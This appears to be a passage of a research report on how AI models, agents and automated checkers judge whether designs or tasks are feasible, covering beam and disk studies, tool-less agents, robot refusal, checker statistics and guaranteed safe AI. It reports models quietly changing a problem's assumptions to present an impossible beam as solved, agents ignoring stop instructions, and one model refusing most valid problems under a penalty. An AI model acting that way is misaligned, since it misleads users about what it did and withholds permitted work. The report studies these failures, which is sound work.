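Here 181.4 kilonewton-metres is the bending moment at which the first span yields, and M is the moment at which the beam yields at the middle support, where the two spans meet. The second span is weaker and yields at 158.0. Standard theory uses this smaller value for M, which gives collapse at λ = 2.251. Using 181.4 gives λ = 2.307. The problem specifies λ = 2.273, so the beam is impossible if M is 158.0 but possible if M is 181.4.

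Sonnet 5.5 accepted this beam and explained that it had chosen 181.4 because that made the stated load consistent. In the valid problems, the models' answers followed the standard rule wherever the choice mattered, and they departed from it only where that made an impossible problem solvable.

Yang and Wang then added the rule to the problem, with a note that all the figures were exact. This stopped Opus 5 from switching to the stronger section, but it rejected the beam in only 5 of 20 replies, up from 0. It accepted the beam in the other 15, and in 13 of those it also stated that the load was impossible.

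### Changing how the question is asked

The ordinary instructions were to answer "cannot solve" if the model could not give a valid answer. A more explicit rule required this response if *any* requested quantity had no valid value. On the 20 impossible beams of the main set, this rule raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 10. Having the model give each answer its own status raised them to 14. In all 14 cases, the model declined only the leftover bending and gave the other three answers correctly. It did not refuse a valid beam in any of the three formats.

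These gains were measured on the beams where Yang and Wang had first noticed the problem, so they compared five requests on new designs. In all five requests, they stated that the figures were exact. In two, they also gave the limit, calculated by a separate program, and stated whether the load or speed was above or below it. In the last, they left out the four or five engineering questions and asked only whether the beam could carry the load without collapsing, or the disk could reach the speed without bursting.

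| Request | Opus 5, beams | Opus 5, disks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | GPT-6-Luna, disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One status, explicit rule | 8 | 11 | 8 | 15 (10) |
| A status for each answer | 12 | 8 | 8 | 11 (13) |
| One status, limit stated | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 (12) |
| A status for each answer, limit stated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 (13) |
| Feasibility question only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 (0) |

Each figure outside brackets is how many of the 20 impossible designs the model rejected. The figure in brackets is how many of the 20 valid designs it refused. Opus 5 and Gemini refused no valid designs.

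Giving each answer its own status got more rejections from Opus 5 on the beam tasks but not on the disk tasks, and it made no difference for Gemini. It is therefore not a dependable way to get more rejections, but it is still worth using because it keeps the valid answers when a model rejects others.

Asking only whether a design was feasible worked much better. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini rejected all 20, including every one they had accepted in a full answer. The difference was clearest on the ten beams overloaded by 0.1% or less. Opus 5 rejected none of these in a full answer under the explicit rule. When asked only about feasibility, it rejected all ten and accepted the valid beams that were equally close to the limit. A perfect score on 40 designs is still compatible with a true rejection rate as low as about 91%.

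The question also named the failure to look for, which was collapse for the beams and bursting for the disks. A designer may not be able to give that help. The result doesn't show that a model would find the limit that matters if it were asked only "Will this machine work?" A designer could ask separately about each known way the design might fail, but this would miss any failure that nobody listed.

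Stating the limit worked about as well, but it has a narrower use. The added text contained the word "above" or "below", so a model could get the right verdict by repeating that word. Also, a program that has calculated the limit can compare the load with it and reject the design without using a language model.

### What a "flawed" status gains and costs

In the first study, Yang and Wang also replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. Four Anthropic models received the same pairs of problems with each version. The quota for Sonnet 5 ran out, so its figures cover 16 pairs instead of 30.

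| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new status raised the rejection rate to nearly 100%, but three of the models solved fewer valid problems. Most of the lost answers were wrong or missing, not wrongful refusals, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each refused only two valid problems and Sonnet 5.5 refused none. The last column shows the net effect. Three models made large gains, while Sonnet 5.5, which had already been rejecting most flaws, lost one pair.

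Opus 5's starting score of 12 was surprisingly low, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 problems in earlier runs with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or whether the model's behaviour varies more than it did across those three runs. In either case, a comparison between two formats is reliable only if both run at about the same time, and a team that depends on a model's rejections should repeat the test regularly.

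### Why scoring only answers encourages guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "cannot solve". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and zero by declining, so it should always answer. Even if there is a 90% chance that no answer exists, a guess can still earn up to 0.1 points on average. A developer who trains or selects models by such scores will therefore favour models that answer.

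A penalty for wrong answers changes this. In the second study, Yang and Wang adapted a proposal by Kalai and colleagues and told the models that a wrong answer would cost nine points. The average score for answering is then

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t.

On disks, both models rejected all 18 impossible cases, up from 5 for Opus 4.8 and 9 for Opus 5, and neither refused a valid disk. The effect on beams was weaker, with Opus 5 rejecting 7 of 20 instead of 1. Nobody trained the models on the new scores, so these results show the effect of an instruction. The instruction also reminded the models that they could decline, which may account for part of the change.

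Other models became too cautious. Haiku 5.5 had refused no valid problems under the ordinary prompt but refused 16 of 20 valid beam problems under the penalty. GPT-6-Luna's refusals of valid problems rose from 18 to 31 of 38, and in all 31 it cited only uncertainty or the penalty. It also refused 31 of the 38 impossible problems but named the violation in only three. A score that counted only refusals of impossible problems would rank it close to much better models, although it refused valid problems just as often.

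The penalty encourages this because a correct rejection earns zero, the same as giving up. A better rule would give one point for a correct solution or a correct "impossible", take away nine for a wrong answer of either kind, and give zero for "unknown". A model that is 95% sure a goal is impossible would then earn 0.5 points on average by reporting it, so it would have a reason to look for the flaw. Yang and Wang did not test such a rule.

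### Agents that lack a necessary tool

An agent that acts step by step has to decide whether to stop and what to report. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision with software tasks such as booking changes and payments. A missing tool doesn't make a task physically impossible, but the agent faces the same choice between stopping and carrying on.

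The FeasiGen method turns solvable tasks into infeasible ones. Three language models first solve each task, and FeasiGen then removes the tools that all the successful runs used. For example, if one run used search and payment and another used an address book and payment, it removes the payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 and confirmed that 95% were infeasible. In about half of the exceptions, another tool could do the same job, such as an encyclopedia in place of a missing dictionary.

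Cheng and colleagues told every agent to judge first whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply only with "STOP" and the reason. Even so, GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, the lowest share of the nine models, and Qwen3.5-9B carried on with 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most feasible tasks but carried on with 54.6% of the infeasible ones, so here too the most skilled model was not the best at stopping. Carrying on used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

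Many of these failures were probably less reckless than they appear from the percentages. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 cases they had classed as completed despite the missing tools. In 91, the agent had given a final answer without calling any required tool, perhaps because it had seen the task in its training data. Answering this way broke the instructions, but it is a different fault from taking useless or harmful actions. For each model, the number of cases they classed as completed equals the number of times it failed to stop, so it is unclear how many of the answers were correct.

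With longer reasoning, two mid-sized Qwen models continued with fewer infeasible tasks, a drop of about 15 percentage points, but the largest Qwen model's share rose from 40% to 45%. In some of the largest model's replies, the reasoning led it to suggest outside services instead of stopping.

Splitting the work between two models had a larger effect. One model planned the task and identified the tools it needed, and the other carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B kept working on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone and 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the planner mattered much more than changing the model that carried out the plan. This fits Yang and Wang's result, since in both cases a model did better when it judged feasibility before starting.

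However, Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks. A planner that stopped every task would have scored a perfect 0%, so a pair could score 2.6% and still wrongly stop many feasible tasks. For agents working alone, the published success rates don't separate wrongful stops from other failures. Anyone who wants to use a pair should first run it on the original tasks, with all their tools restored, and count how often it stops.

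### Teaching robots to refuse

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. If all its training examples show a robot carrying out the instruction, it has no example of what to do when someone asks for a cup that isn't there.

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot-control model on pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair fits the scene, and the other refers to a missing object or a condition that does not hold. Under the paper's method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, the model detects that an instruction rests on a false premise, explains or corrects the mistake in words, and proposes an alternative that the robot can carry out. The paper reports that this improved the detection of false premises by 97.56% over the baseline and increased successful responses to such instructions by 50.78%.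 Neither figure measures how often the robot refuses an instruction that it could have followed.

Work on the problem has continued. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) cites a paper by Jang, Choi and colleagues titled *VLA policies do not know when not to act*.

Another approach is to make refusal one of the agent's actions. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* describes a simulated navigation test, VLN-NF, in which the agent can choose "NOT-FOUND" if its goal doesn't exist. The agent also needs a rule for when to use this action. For example, a robot that has searched three of a building's four rooms for a tool can report that it hasn't found the tool yet, but it has to search the fourth room before reporting that the tool isn't in the building.

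Tests of refusal need enough impossible instructions. In the Persian dataset, only 13 of the 258 instructions are infeasible, and only five are among the 99 used for the final test. A planner that never refused would therefore judge feasibility correctly for 95% of the test instructions. Paired instructions like those of Hsieh and colleagues avoid this problem, because a robot that either accepts everything or refuses everything would score 50%.

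### What a rejection should contain

If an agent only says "cannot solve", the user has to guess whether the goal is impossible, the agent lacks a tool, or the calculation was too long. In a useful rejection, the agent explains which limit the design breaks and by how much, which assumptions that result depends on, and what minimal changes would make the goal feasible.

Opus 5.5 came close to this in a reply about a beam 0.01% beyond collapse. It gave the collapse factor, 1.68934, and the stated one, 1.68951. It explained that the weaker section governs at the middle support, identified the one question with no valid answer, and worked through the other three. Because the format allowed only one status, it had to leave all four answers blank in the part that a program would read.

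The beam that collapses at 2.251 can serve as a fuller example.

| Part of the rejection | Content for this beam |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Impossible as specified |
| Limit broken | Collapse of the first span, at a load factor of 2.251 |
| Excess | The specified factor is 2.273, which is 1% too high |
| Assumptions that decide the verdict | The weaker section governs at the middle support; all figures are exact |
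| Answers that remain valid | The first yield load, its location and the limit for repeated loading |
| Smallest changes, any one of which is enough | Lower the load factor to 2.25; make the second span 6% stronger; or use steel with a yield stress of 359 megapascals instead of 355 |

The 6% comes from setting λ to 2.273 in the equation for the collapse load and solving for M, which gives 167.3 kilonewton-metres, compared with the 158.0 that the second span can carry. These changes only bring the beam to the edge of collapse, and an engineer would want a much larger safety margin in a real structure.

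The rejection needs to state both assumptions because the verdict could change if either is false. If the figures are rounded, a 1% excess is too small to prove the goal impossible, and the verdict should be "unknown" until someone measures the beam more accurately. Rounding would not explain a 30% excess. A user who sees both the excess and the assumptions can tell whether a better measurement is worth the trouble.

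When an agent can't reach a goal because it lacks a tool or permission, it should say which one is missing and use a label other than "impossible". If it answers "unknown", it should describe what it tried.

The agent should also check the changes it suggests, because a stronger span may be too heavy for its supports, and an object that a robot offers to fetch instead may be out of reach. It should leave the choice of change to the user. If it solves a changed version anyway, it should still report that the original is impossible and say that the new answer applies only to the changed specification. The models that switched to the stronger section found a way to make the beam work, but they reported it as a solution to the original problem.

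## Judging how far a checker can be trusted

The 

proportion of the designs a checker accepts that will fail depends on both the checker's error rates and how many of the designs it was given were infeasible.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs are feasible, and a checker passes 95% of the feasible designs and 5% of the infeasible ones. It accepts 95 feasible designs and 45 infeasible ones, so 32% of the 140 designs it accepts are infeasible. If 500 of the 1,000 were feasible, the same checker would accept 475 feasible designs and 25 infeasible ones, so only 5% of the designs it accepted would be infeasible.

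A second check can help a great deal, depending on how its errors relate to those of the first. The table is for a second check with the same overall error rates as the first.

| Checks applied | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted | Share of accepted designs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Two, with independent errors | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false acceptances | 90 | 23 | 20% |

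*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Independence is hard to ensure, since two simulators may share the same wrong friction value. Running the second check on infeasible designs that the first has accepted tests this. The second check's error rate on those designs is the one that matters, and it may be far above 5%.

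### What a search does to the error rates

These figures assume that the designs were made without regard to the checker. An agent that revises each rejected design and tries again breaks that assumption. If the goal is impossible and each new design has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 20 attempts is 64%. The chance is higher if the rejections help the agent find the checker's mistakes. In RoboBuilder, all 15 of the first designs to pass the simulator failed on the real course.

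A checker can get a perfect score on random cases and still miss the error that a planner will run into. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write game rules as programs, which a planner then used as its world model. A program passed the check if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games. In one game, a tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the planner's games. A program without this rule could pass the check, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. But a planner using such a program scored 40% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

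If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. For the tiebreak rule, that is 36% with 40 games, 8% with 100 and 0.6% with 200. The same formula applies to a design checker. If the checker has a blind spot that affects one random design in 1,000, a test on 500 random designs will miss it 61% of the time, even though a planner's search may lead directly to it.

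Testing on the planner's own cases addresses this problem. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, in which a player has to work out hidden information, and gave the planner a faulty program for working it out. The program passed the random check with no mismatches in 8,156 comparisons, but the planner then lost every game using it. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner produced four mismatches, enough to reject the program. A systematic search for counterexamples also found the fault after examining 17 states, though such a search can take exponentially longer in larger games. Because Beacon was designed to have a fault of this kind, the result is evidence that the remedy can work, but not of how common such faults are.

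### Measuring a checker

A test set should contain impossible cases at known distances beyond a limit, and feasible cases at the same distances on the other side. Yang and Wang's beams and disks form such a set. Results at each distance show where a checker starts to fail, which a single score would not show. On one set of beams, Fable 5.1 rejected all six that were 0.1% beyond collapse but none of the six that were 0.03% beyond it. It rejected none of the 30 valid beams. It missed some larger overloads in other sets, so this result does not establish a dependable threshold.

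The impossible cases in a test must be recognisable only by their flaw. In Yang and Wang's earlier study, the stated load or speed alone was nearly enough to identify them, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have done well by treating large numbers as suspicious. In the later study, load or speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.57, close to guessing.

Unanswered cases need to be counted separately from acceptances and rejections. On 20 impossible beams, Gemini 4 Argon rejected three, accepted two and returned no answer to 15, mostly because it ran out of time. Counting those 15 as rejections would have given it 18 out of 20. It also returned no answer to four of the 20 valid beams, which the same rule would have counted as false rejections. Yang and Wang counted a missing answer to an impossible problem as a miss.

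The test should also include designs that a planner found by searching against the checker. The planner should search as hard as it usually does and keep every design the checker accepts. A more reliable method, such as building the designs or running an independent simulator, then determines how many of them work. The results should list the false acceptance rate for these designs separately from the rate for the fixed cases, because the two can differ enormously.

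Small tests support only weak claims. If a checker accepts none of 59 impossible plans, its false acceptance rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 plans without an error. Aguilar Martín proves a similar bound for game programs: after N random games without a mismatch, the share of games containing an undetected error is at most ln(1/δ)/N, where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. For 2,000 games and a risk of 5%, the bound is 0.15%. It applies only to games drawn in the same way as the test games, so a program can satisfy it and still lose every game of Beacon.

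### Setting a threshold from past cases

Many checks return a score, such as a simulated safety margin, and someone has to decide what score is good enough. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from past cases whose outcomes are known.

If a checker has scored 99 designs that failed when people built them, those scores can be used to limit how often it accepts infeasible designs. A new design is accepted only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest of the 99. If the new design is infeasible and comes from the same source as the old failures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. This limit holds however the checker calculates its scores, but if the scores are uninformative, very few good designs will be accepted.

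The same method can limit false rejections. Using the scores of 99 designs that worked, the checker rejects a new design only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of them. If the threshold from the failures is 72 and the one from the successes is 58, the checker accepts designs above 72, sets aside those below 58, and returns "unknown" for those in between. A score below 58 is a good reason not to build a design, but it doesn't justify the verdict "impossible".

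The 5% is a share of the infeasible designs, so the share of accepted designs that are infeasible still depends on the base rate. The 5% is also an average over the sets of past cases that someone might have collected, so with a particular set of 99, the true rate could easily be 8%.

The argument depends on new cases resembling old ones. More exactly, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that all safety claims based on testing need some assumption of this kind. Their example is a self-driving car that has completed a million miles safely. That record may stop predicting the car's safety if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

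A planner that searches for high scores also breaks the condition, because its infeasible designs will score higher than the old failures did. The past cases should therefore come from the same planner, searching equally hard against the same checker. If the planner, the checker or the amount of search changes, someone has to collect new cases and reset the threshold.

### When "unknown" is the right verdict

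A checker should return "unknown" when a design has passed the quick checks but has not had a fuller test, when it exceeds a limit by less than the measurement error, or when a search runs out of time without reaching an answer.

Even an ideal checker would have to leave some cases undecided. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) considers a system that never makes a false claim and that people assume to be this reliable. Under the paper's strict definitions, such a system cannot solve some tasks, including planning tasks, that a human can easily and provably solve. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour above a certain complexity. It recommends that each case come with its own proof, which a checker can verify quickly. Neither result gives the share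 of ordinary designs that would be affected.

A checker that always returns "unknown" makes no mistakes but is useless, so its developers should report how often it returns that result. An "unknown" should also lead to further checking, such as a better simulation or a test of one part.

### A correct rejection: Newman's energy machine

Each extra check also discards some feasible designs. In the example of the 1,000 designs, a second check raises the number of feasible designs lost from five to about ten. Two inventions that critics declared impossible illustrate what makes a judgment of impossibility reliable.

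In 1980, the American inventor Joseph Newman applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". It consisted of a heavy magnet that turned beside or inside a large copper coil, with batteries as the power source. *Newman v. Quigg* (Jackson, 1988), the trial court's decision, recounts that the Patent Office's appeal board called such a machine impossible. The board held that once an examiner points out a conflict with known scientific principles, the applicant must show either that the invention does not violate them or that the principles are wrong.

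Newman sued, and the evidence at first seemed to favour him. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989) describes several test reports, from universities and elsewhere, in which the machine appeared to produce more energy than it used. The trial court's appointed expert called the evidence "overwhelming" and noted that no measurements contradicted it. The court then had the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, test the machine.

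According to *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986), the machine was difficult to test because it produced sharp pulses of current that many instruments measure wrongly. Such errors may account for some of the earlier results. The team therefore measured input and output by at least two nearly independent methods each. Across 77 measurements, the machine delivered between 27% and 77% of the energy it took from the batteries. A filter that removed the sharpest spikes made the measured input lower than the true input, which made the machine look more efficient than it was.

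Newman's side objected that the laboratory had filtered out radio-frequency energy that might have been recharging the batteries. The laboratory had not measured battery life, but it had published its test plan in advance, and Newman had not objected to it. When Hebner asked where to measure the output, Newman left without answering, on his lawyer's advice. Jackson accepted the laboratory's results and upheld the refusal, and the appeals court affirmed the decision.

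The test covered one machine under the conditions the laboratory tried. Conservation of energy is the reason to reject every machine of this kind, and the test did not need to establish that law. The test was useful because it resolved the conflict between the law and the earlier measurements.

### A wrong rejection: the rocket in a vacuum

On 13 January 1920, the *New York Times* published an editorial about the physicist Robert Goddard, who had proposed that a rocket could travel beyond the atmosphere. *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reproduces the editorial, in which the newspaper accepted that his rocket could work within the atmosphere. But according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the newspaper claimed that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react" and accused Goddard of not understanding this.

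The law it relied on, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, is correct. The mistake was to assume that a rocket pushes against the air, when it pushes against its own exhaust. A rocket that expels 2 kilograms of gas per second at 2,000 metres per second gives the gas 4,000 units of momentum every second, and the gas pushes back with a force of 4,000 newtons. This calculation doesn't include the surrounding air, which reduces the thrust and slows the rocket down.

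The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. It said that "further investigation and experimentation" had confirmed Newton's findings. Astronautics Now objects that this wording implies the question was still open in 1920. Newton's laws had already answered it, and anyone who drew a boundary around the rocket and listed what crossed it would have found the exhaust that the newspaper had overlooked.

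### When to allow a physical test

Both critics confidently appealed to a law of physics, so telling the right rejection from the wrong one requires checking the calculation. Rejecting Newman's claim was right because he said that more energy came out than went in, which contradicts the law directly, and he had no evidence for the source he proposed, a conversion of matter into energy. Rejecting Goddard's was wrong because the critic's reasoning left something out.

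A rejection can therefore stand without a physical test if the checker has written out the calculation, the conditions of the limit hold, and nobody has identified a missing term or a wrong input. If someone identifies one, the checker should first redo the calculation, which would have been enough in Goddard's case. A physical test is appropriate if the dispute remains after that, or if credible measurements contradict the calculation, as they seemed to in Newman's case.

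A rejection based on a simulator, a score or a series of failed attempts should always be open to a test, because it depends on a model that could be wrong. The test is worth running if the time it can be expected to save is greater than the time it takes. For example, if a build takes two hours and a working design would save 100 hours, the chance that the rejection is wrong only has to exceed 2%.

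The Newman case also suggests how to make such a test fair. Both sides should agree beforehand on what to measure and where, and independent instruments should measure anything that could decide the result. The test should leave the machine intact. *In re Newman*, an article in the *Akron Law Review*, reports that the appeals court intervened against orders authorising the Patent Office to dismantle and destroy Newman's machine, but still allowed the office to test it.

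### Proving safety relative to a world model

A measured error rate depends on which cases the testers tried. For AI systems that could do great harm, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 relying on proofs instead, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without a complete proof, the verifier can give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

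In a world model for a robot arm, the arm might travel between 5 and 20 centimetres after a stop command. The specification might be that the arm never touches a person. The verifier would then have to prove that the controller always issues the command early enough to prevent contact, even if the arm travels the full 20 centimetres.

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still.

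The proof is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, as it does in Lobel and Parr's bound on prediction errors.

### The objection and the reply

Critics argue that this approach leaves the hardest part undone. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that it only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal design errors, but the proof did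 not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. In one analysis of Mars missions that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk. Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and that this data is often the hardest thing to obtain.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. A model that allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't, is called a *sound over-approximation*. A proof that none of the outcomes it allows is harmful also holds in reality. The hover limit works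 the same way, because it allows for perfect rotors.

Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if observations depart from the model. She argues that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. She limits the claim to fields where the science is well understood and chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electrical grids, and excludes chatbots.

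A checker that uses a sound over-approximation also rejects some safe plans. Ammann suggests screening a virus by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. A looser model leads to more false rejections, and one loose enough to cover everything may not allow any useful proof. One commenter on her post calls it "risible" to claim that it is feasible to build sound models tight enough to be useful, and asks for a working demonstration.

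The dispute is mainly about whether a bound can be both sound and tight enough to reject real designs, and the answer varies by field. A bound on a drone's hovering power is both. No one has shown the same for a toy-brick robot with slipping gears and loose joints. Ammann's own example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot performs well, but the simulator's error has no certified limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct.

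Later work has started with the systems that are easiest to model correctly. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on the proposal, and Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to pay for specialised ones. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann sets out a revised plan that moves £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The plan cites earlier verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence for proofs about software, whose rules people write, but much weaker evidence for proofs about friction or airflow.

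The plan also concedes part of the critics' point. As AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these carefully. For a feasibility checker, they include the friction values, the conditions attached to the limits and the list of effects that the model leaves out. Even with a proof that a design works if all of these are right, people still need measurements to establish that they are.
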